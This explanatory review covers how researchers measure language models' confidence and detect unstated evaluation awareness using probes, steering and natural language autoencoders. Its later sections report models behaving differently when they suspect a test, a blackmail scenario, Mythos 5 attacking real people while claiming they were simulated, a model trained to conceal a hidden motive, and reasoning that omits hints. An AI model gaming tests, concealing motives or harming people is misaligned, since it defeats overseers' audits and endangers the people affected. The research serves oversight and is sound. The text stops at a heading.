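Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers rated at 0.7 are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

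ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose three chatbots each answer ten questions and get five right.

| Chatbot | Confidence in its five right answers | Confidence in its five wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

Chatbot B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding wrong answers. Chatbot C has the worst calibration error, yet a confidence threshold of 0.95 would catch every mistake. An operator could also fix C's calibration by relabelling its scores, but no relabelling would make A's or B's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

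Temperature scaling is a common way to correct output probabilities. It divides all the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on a separate set of 1,000 questions, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. If one answer led its only rival by 8 logits, dividing by 4.1 would lower its probability from 0.9997 to 0.88. They call the result calibrated confidence.

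An auditor can also compare a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence instead of with the truth. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this match faithful calibration. A model that is internally 95% confident in a wrong answer and states 95% is faithful but still overconfident.

### Which readings predict mistakes

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several readings of confidence on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. The table shows how well each reading separated right answers from wrong ones.

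| Reading | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the probabilities for the first output token | 0.701 |
| Linear probes, depending on layer and token | 0.619 to 0.837 |
| Number of correct answers in ten further attempts | 0.999 |

The last figure should be read with caution because the measure Cacioli calls self-consistency counts how many of the ten attempts were correct, which requires the answer key. The figure shows that the model was usually either always right or always wrong on a question. An auditor without the key could only check whether the ten answers agreed, and a model that repeated the same mistake ten times would pass that check.

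Training can make stated confidence more informative. Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of its ten attempts were correct. The first version made stated confidence slightly less informative, because it used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly every example taught the model to output a high number. A second version included all the questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model then stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli added the second version after the first failed, so the result needs replication.

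### Whether confidence drives the decision to abstain

A model may not use a signal even if that signal predicts its mistakes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use such a signal in a four-phase study of when they decline to answer.

In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the calibrated confidence in each answer. In a separate run, they showed each model its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

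The second phase added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on all the questions in the first phase. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or topic. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

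This is good evidence of a link, because the researchers measured confidence before the model had any option to abstain. But calibrated confidence alone leaves most of the decisions unexplained. Its pseudo-R², the counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes, was only 0.106, which is low even for a measure that tends to be lower than ordinary R².

In the third phase, the researchers intervened on Gemma. They took 25 questions on which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. They used the difference in average activations between the two sets as a steering direction and applied it at the last token before the answer. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

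Kumaran, Daw and colleagues attribute 67.1% of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. This division is less informative than it looks, because the shift of confidence was almost bound to account for most of the effect. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so its decision to abstain depended entirely on the gap in probability between abstaining and the answers, and the "shift of confidence" is the change in that gap. The steering direction was also derived from the gap, so it may partly represent a readiness to abstain instead of doubt about the answer. The experiment still establishes that something in the activations just before the answer controls the decision.

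In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. But the models didn't apply the rule exactly. At a threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%, although the rule required it to answer. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and picked the most effective.

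### A poor guide to mistakes that still predicts abstention

In all four models, stated confidence predicted mistakes less well than calibrated confidence did, but it helped predict abstention. The last two columns show how much the pseudo-R² for free abstention rose from adding each measure to a statistical model that already included the other.

| Model | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, calibrated | Gain from adding stated | Gain from adding calibrated |
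|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Gemma's stated confidence is therefore useful to an auditor for predicting when Gemma will decline to answer, even though it barely helps detect errors. The stated confidence can't itself affect that decision, because the model produced it in a separate run. It can only reflect something that also influences whether the model abstains.

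To look for a common source of stated and calibrated confidence, the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The probes predicted both stated confidence (R² of 0.39) and calibrated confidence (0.58), but these predictions were largely independent of each other. The activations explained a further 0.27 of the variation in stated confidence beyond what calibrated confidence explained, and a further 0.45 of the variation in calibrated confidence beyond what stated confidence explained.

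The calibrated figure is unsurprising, because later layers compute the output probabilities from these activations. The stated figure is more interesting, because the model had not yet given the answer it would later rate. The same activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information they contained about correctness beyond the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention. Gemma apparently declined questions because of its confidence and had no better information about its mistakes.

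### A signal formed just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence to a different place. They considered whether a model works out its confidence when asked, or forms an assessment while answering and retrieves it later.

They mainly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions with short free-text answers. The prompt contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. Gemma's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. Any confidence signal at that point must therefore have formed without the instructions to rate the answer.

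Several interventions pointed to the line break:

- Steering there raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best later, in layers 30 to 35.
- Replacing the answer with averaged activations made the rating collapse. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none.
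- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and copying in the other direction raised it.
- With a shortened prompt, preventing the final colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition.

The copying experiment is especially convincing because the question and answer stayed the same while the rating moved towards the other question's rating. To rule out general disruption, the researchers compared these swaps with swaps between questions of similar confidence. The partial effects elsewhere suggest that information about confidence also reaches the rating by other routes. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, averaging out the line break had no effect, probably because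 the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

At the line break, a probe predicted the stated rating with an R² of about 0.75. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, so the signal was more than a copy of those probabilities.

At the last token before the answer, a probe for stated confidence had an R² of only about 0.2, and steering, restoring or averaging out the activations did not change the rating. A probe could also read stated confidence at the token after the line break, but steering there did not change the rating either.

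### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies come from Google DeepMind and share a lead author. Both intervened on Gemma 3 27B, so a difference between models can't explain their results. One found activations at the last token before the answer that control abstention and predict stated confidence fairly well. The other found that activations at that position have no effect on stated confidence.

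The results of the two interventions are compatible because the experiments measured different outputs. The abstention experiment didn't test whether steering changed the stated rating, and the model had no option to abstain in the rating experiment. Abstaining is also a choice about the next token, so activations just before the answer feed directly into it, whereas the model writes its rating much later, when it can read the finished answer.

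The difference in tasks probably explains why probes read stated confidence better in one case than in the other. A multiple-choice prompt includes the correct answer, so the model can compare it with the other options, but a free-text question gives the model no answer to assess until it writes one. A control in the abstention study supports this explanation. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, didn't predict either kind of confidence.

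The rating experiment also held the answer fixed by including it in the prompt. In ordinary use, the activations before the answer help determine the answer that the model then rates, so they could influence the rating indirectly even though steering them had no effect in this experiment.

The studies differ in interpretation. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues suggest that stated and calibrated confidence both derive from the activations before the answer. The null results in the other study make this doubtful for stated confidence. A probe may predict stated confidence only because questions that leave the model uncertain before it answers usually also get low ratings afterwards. Steering Gemma before it answers multiple-choice questions, then asking for a rating, would test this directly.

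### Components that push stated confidence up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it overconfident. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer questions and rate each answer from 0 to 99. They then replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones, selected the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings, and traced which components contributed most to the difference. In each model, they found largely the same components across different sets of questions. These were mostly in the middle and later layers.

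These components don't seem to respond to whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". Replacing this with the correct answer, "politician", had much the same effect as replacing it with "priest" or even "board game". On average, all the substitutions reduced the preference for high ratings by similar amounts. Evidently, the rating was higher because the answer was the model's own.

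That finding is some evidence against the view that stated confidence is an assessment of the answer. But Zhao and colleagues searched only among wrong answers that the model preferred to the correct one, where any such assessment had already failed. Their models were also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.71. A model could assess its answers to some extent and still be biased towards whatever it has just written.

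To correct the overconfidence, the researchers altered the ten highest-ranked components while the model wrote its rating. They either replaced each component's output with an average or steered it away from overconfidence. The table shows the calibration error for the four cases in which they also tried Platt scaling, which adjusts the model's stated confidence using a curve fitted to graded answers, without changing the model itself.

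| Model and questions | Unaltered | Components averaged out | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

The gains from steering are large but somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the best strength for the same questions they used to measure the error. Platt scaling did better in all four cases and doesn't require access to the network. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods. Their experiment is valuable to an auditor as evidence that a few components strongly affect a model's stated confidence.

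Lower calibration error didn't always make the ratings more useful. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers increased the steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The ratings had probably become more like chatbot B's, with about the right average but less information about which answers were wrong.

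### Two nearly unrelated directions

Even if a model's stated confidence responds so weakly to the truth, the model might hold a better estimate elsewhere. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe had an R² of 0.55 and the second had an R² of 0.85.

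In Qwen2.5-7B, information about accuracy and information about stated confidence seem to be largely separate. The two probes' directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. That alone is weak evidence of separation, because several different directions can often predict the same quantity about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the probe for stated confidence kept at least 96% of its R². When they removed the directions for stated confidence instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its R².

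Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information needed for honest confidence but fail to express it. The AUROC of 0.59 for correctness in the abstention study fits poorly with this, but the tasks differ. Predicting the success rate over 50 attempts is easier than predicting whether one answer will be right, and a probe may do it partly by recognising hard kinds of question. Such a probe is still useful, but it wouldn't show that the model has assessed its own answer.

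They also report that confidence and accuracy point in opposing directions when a model must rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect". The name seems premature, because their prompt asks for the rating first and they read the activations before the model writes anything, so written reasoning couldn't have caused the change. The request to do both tasks may have caused it.

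Their remedy uses the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steers the model until its stated confidence matches. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that steering can control the stated number. But the probe and the software, rather than the model, use the model's internal estimate to set that number, and an operator could display the probe's reading instead.

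### Choosing a reading

The best measure of a model's confidence depends on what an auditor wants to predict. An operator who wants to send doubtful answers to a person for checking needs the measure that best separates right answers from wrong ones on similar questions. In these experiments, that was usually the calibrated output probability or a probe of the model's activations, and stated confidence was a poor substitute. Many commercial models expose neither probabilities nor activations, so outsiders may have only stated confidence to use.

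To predict when a model will decline to answer, an auditor should use both its stated and calibrated confidence, and still expect some predictions to be wrong. Even after the researchers accounted for both measures, Gemma's activations before the answer predicted which questions it would decline with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what additional information the activations contain.

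Stated confidence matters most as information for users. Miao and Ungar give the example of a doctor who reads that a model is 95% confident in a diagnosis when it is right only 40% of the time. Correcting the number to 40% would warn the doctor, but if the correction changes only the wording, the model will still offer diagnoses it should withhold.

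## Whether this is a test: reading a belief the model does not state

A language model may also estimate whether a conversation is a test or real use. This estimate, known as evaluation awareness, can make an audit misleading, because a model that behaves better when it estimates that it is being tested will look safer in testing than it is in use.

Suppose an auditor counts how often a coding agent deletes files without permission. Let q be the share of runs in which the agent estimates that it is in a test, r₁ the rate of deletions in those runs, and r₀ the rate in all other runs. The overall rate is

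rate = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

If r₁ and r₀ are the same in testing as in use, and only q differs, then

rate in use − rate in tests = (q_tests − q_use)·(r₀ − r₁)

Suppose the agent recognises half of all tests and never mistakes real work for a test. It deletes files in 2% of the runs it believes are tests and in 10% of the others. The auditor will measure a deletion rate of 6%, but the rate in real work will be 10%.

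The gap is zero if either bracket is zero, so an agent that recognises every test but behaves the same way regardless still gives accurate results. The auditor learns only about q from reading the estimate, and has to change the estimate and observe what the agent does to learn whether r₁ and r₀ differ.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest way to try this is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user peralice, describes a quick experiment on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, using a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

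This is tentative evidence that r₁ and r₀ differ for Fable 5.2, at least on one task. The added line changes the prompt and not just the estimate, so it may also work as a hint that somebody wants good behaviour.

A larger experiment suggests that such hints matter. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the models' answers depended only on whether they took the request for a test, the two framings should have moved compliance in opposite directions. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious.

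### What probes can read

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is, so several groups have instead trained linear probes on model activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studies one large model. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compare several.

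| Date and models | Contrast used to train the probe | What the probe had to separate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Llama 3.3 70B | For example, answering "yes" or "no" when asked about undergoing an evaluation | Prompts typical of testing and of deployment | AUROC 0.816 |
| May 2026, five models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters | "Your answer will be scored for correctness" or "A friend is asking you this casually" | New prompts with the same kind of contrast | Accuracy 0.71 to 1.00 |
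| August 2026, six models from 7 to 49 billion parameters | "You are talking to an AI evaluator" or "You are talking to a real user" | Prompts from an honesty benchmark and from real users | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer |

The perfect scores in the second row are the least informative. Those prompts include a statement of whether the answer will count, so a probe can succeed by detecting that statement. The other two studies are harder tests because they evaluate the probe on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

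Nguyen and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters gave 0.598, and random directions gave 0.517, so the probe must respond to more than long or heavily formatted prompts. The 0.816 is slightly inflated, though, because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same questions on which they reported the score.

These baselines don't rule out that the probe is detecting vocabulary or the general style of a benchmark question. Vocabulary alone was enough to match the probes for users' age. Nayan and colleagues examined style by asking 37 models directly whether transcripts came from an evaluation. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like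 casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had mostly been recognising the format, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance.

Probes can have the same weakness as those stated answers. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Devbunova, who found that probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat mainly tracked format. Devbunova also found that training on data that separates format from purpose recovered a real signal. A probe score on this subject is hard to interpret without such a control.

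Nguyen and colleagues ran the Llama probe on four existing sets of safety-test prompts designed to study deception, and it classified between 37% and 100% of each set as test-like. It is unclear exactly what the probe detected, but developers can use the result to see which tests look least like real use, even if the model never acts on the signal.

### Representing it, stating it and responding to steering

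In the August 2026 study, probes detected a distinction between tests and real use in all six models. To measure stated awareness in the same models, Heidari and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark and had another language model score them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0.

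The probe's reading barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted them at least as well. Even so, steering along the probe's direction could make the models mention tests more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. In Qwen3 32B the effect was irregular, and many of the steered responses were empty.

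Heidari and colleagues conclude that representing the distinction, stating it and responding to steering are separate, so an auditor can't infer one from another. That seems right as practical advice, but the low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers validated the probe by testing whether it could separate benchmark prompts from real users' prompts, but calculated the correlation using benchmark prompts alone. The internal estimate may have varied little among those prompts, and stated awareness hardly varied, so a real link would have been hard to detect.

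The steering result also leaves out what matters most to an auditor. Pushing a model towards "AI evaluator" made it write more about evaluation, which doesn't establish that the same push changes how honest it is. Other studies that looked at behaviour had mixed results:

- Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along their probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.
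- Li and colleagues found that steering two Qwen models towards evaluation awareness made their answers more informal, the opposite of what the label predicts.
- Hua and colleagues, whose probe design the August study copied, reported that steering could make a test-aware model act more as it would in deployment.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separately labelled components. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so a gain from steering doesn't show that the feature's label explains the gain.

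### Turning an activation into text

Probes and Transluce's decoders answer questions that an auditor chooses. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces an open-ended description of an activation instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The method works as follows:

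1. The researchers run some text through the original model and record its activations at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. They insert this list of numbers into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place of one token. The verbalizer then writes a description of under 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs its own list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

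With h for the original activations, the quantity that training tries to make small is the average of

‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The researchers report a measure equivalent to R², which reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write what a language model reading the passage would be "thinking about" at that point. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training.

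These precautions seem to have worked. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Suspicion on a coding benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not state. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description at each, and had a language model check whether the description referred to a test. If any of the 50 descriptions did, they counted the whole transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

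| Transcripts | Descriptions suggested a test | Model's output suggested a test |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% | At most 5% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% | 0% |
| Real Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% | Not the focus |
| Anthropic staff's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) | Not the focus |

The figures for the benchmark, the destructive-actions test and real conversations come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a wider audience. In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

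The 26% doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 put a 26% probability on being in a test, as the researchers themselves point out. It also depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If a share e of descriptions mention a test and the mentions are independent, the share of transcripts counted as aware is

1 − (1 − e)^50

This equals 26% when e is only 0.6%, or about one description in 166. The mentions are probably not independent, so the true share may be higher. Even so, most descriptions of a transcript counted as aware could contain no mention of tests.

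Comparison with real use is therefore essential. The method flagged under 1% of conversations on Claude.ai, which shows that it rarely raises a false alarm on ordinary conversations. Few of those conversations look like benchmark problems, though, so they are less suitable for comparison with a coding benchmark. The staff's coding sessions are closer, and both of the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. But 50 sessions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

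It is also unclear what counts as awareness. One description that the grader accepted included the remark that the text was consistent with the format of a SWE-bench task. The model may have seen many such problems in training and linked the format to the benchmark's name. The remark is evidence that the activations encode the benchmark's identity, but a model could recognize the benchmark without treating its own situation as a test.

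Two checks support the measure. The researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests, and the rate of apparent awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though some of the differences were within the noise. When they also steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with testing, the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations tested, including some where the model never mentioned a test.

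The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation, a simulated office gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions did. The sampled tokens were often outside the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right beside a stated suspicion did not mention it.

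### How an accurate reconstruction can contain false sentences

The descriptions often include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

This is possible because training scores the description as a whole. Suppose, for example, that a description contains three sentences and the reconstruction error is 0.300.

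| Sentence removed | Is it true? | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| "The text concerns Korean history" | Yes | 0.500 |
| "The text cites a famous royal chronicle" | No | 0.320 |
| "The model takes this for a test" | Yes | 0.301 |

Training would reward the verbalizer more for the false sentence about the chronicle than for the true sentence about a test. The false sentence brings the reconstruction closer to the activations for Korean history. The true sentence barely improves the reconstruction, because the estimate of whether this is a test makes up a tiny part of the activations.

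In the researchers' measurements, removing true claims increased the error more on average than removing false ones, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could only check claims about the text, because nobody has ground truth for claims about what the model took the situation to be.

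The starting summaries add another uncertainty. Their style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through the later training. Their content may also have had a lasting effect, since they were one model's guesses about what another would be thinking. In the blackmail evaluation, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The activations may well have encoded something about an artificial situation, but the verbalizer supplied the first-person wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

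The verbalizer, like Transluce's decoders, might also make inferences of its own. If the activations encode an engineer, an affair and a threatened shutdown, the verbalizer could infer that this is a safety test even if the original model had not. It receives only one token's activations at a time, which limits such inferences but doesn't prevent them.

### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output by editing them. They passed both the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, then steered the model along the difference between the two results:

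Δ = reconstructor(edited text) − reconstructor(original text)

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and steered the model at that one token. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is only moderate evidence of a plan, because the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

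A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, left everything about odd or even unchanged, and used the edit to steer the model. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, so the descriptions evidently contained information about the reward that influenced the choice. However, the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

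The descriptions are fair evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represents being in a test without mentioning it. But neither experiment changed the model's estimate of whether it was in a test and measured how it then behaved, so the descriptions don't give an auditor the difference between r₀ and r₁.

They can't establish completeness either, because the reconstructions leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained and each verbalizer reads only one layer. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. The method writes hundreds of tokens for every token it examines, which makes it impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

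### Finding a hidden motive

A separate experiment tested whether the descriptions help with a complete audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it estimated a reward model would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if it identified the motive behind the odd behaviour.

Without access to the model's training data, agents that could read the descriptions won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the descriptions won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. This is a clear improvement on a hard task, but agents with the descriptions still failed at least 85% of their audits, and they didn't find significantly more of the individual quirks.

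The choice of layer made the task easier than a real audit, because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't know which layer to read. The researchers trained this verbalizer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. Verbalizers trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used to study evaluation awareness, produced text about particular quirks but not about the motive.

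### When the model does state its suspicion

Newer models mention tests far more often than Opus 4.6 did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also covers this result.

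When a model says it may be in a test, auditors can read that suspicion without access to its activations, and they know the model had the possibility in mind when it chose what to do. But a model may raise the possibility without accepting it, then proceed as if the situation were real. Auditors also need to compare how often the model raises the possibility in tests with how often it does so in ordinary use. If a model raised it in 96% of tests and 48% of real tasks, raising it would only double the odds that a situation was a test.

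A model's silence about being tested is even less informative, as the destructive-coding test showed. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning may also recognise a test without writing that down.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects Mythos 5.2's choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong user cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of them. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound, because an auditor needs both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a test result.

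Believing that a situation is a test does not always make a model behave better. During one of AISI's tests of hacking skills in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model's reasoning often described the targets as simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

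A model may therefore state a belief that nobody is real when it attacks, even if that belief did not cause the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems wise, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones could do the same once deployed.

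## Written reasoning and the hints it leaves out

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps are stated estimates. Unlike a confidence rating given after the answer, they also affect the answer, because the model reads them as it continues writing. If the model writes that 6 + 9 = 15, a later step can use the 15.

The model can still read the question while it writes the answer, so the question can also influence the answer directly, without going through the written steps. Faithful reasoning would include whatever influenced the answer, but an auditor can't tell from the reasoning alone what it leaves out.

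### A hint towards the wrong answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an influence themselves. Suppose they ask a model which deficiency causes pellagra, with the options thiamine (A), niacin (B), vitamin C (C) and vitamin D (D). The model correctly answers B. They ask again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the model switches to A. Its reasoning now reads "Pellagra affects the nerves, and thiamine deficiency damages nerves, so the answer is A." The reasoning doesn't mention the professor's opinion, even though that was the only change to the question.

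The researchers repeat this with many questions and calculate

acknowledgement rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

If the model changes its answer on 20 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 5 of those 20 cases, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 80 questions, so it doesn't mean that the model's reasoning omits something important in 75% of ordinary conversations.

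The design is good at showing that an influence changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning, because the researchers know what they added. Some switched answers may still be accidental, since a model can change its answer after any small change to the prompt. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the hint would show how often that happens.

A mention of the hint is harder to interpret. The model may be restating the prompt, and the rest of its reasoning could still be a poor account of how it reached the answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) point out that a monitor can do well in these experiments just by matching the hint in the prompt to its mention in the reasoning. A monitor can't do this for a habit the model picked up in training, because the prompt contains nothing to match.

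### Results from 2023 to 2026

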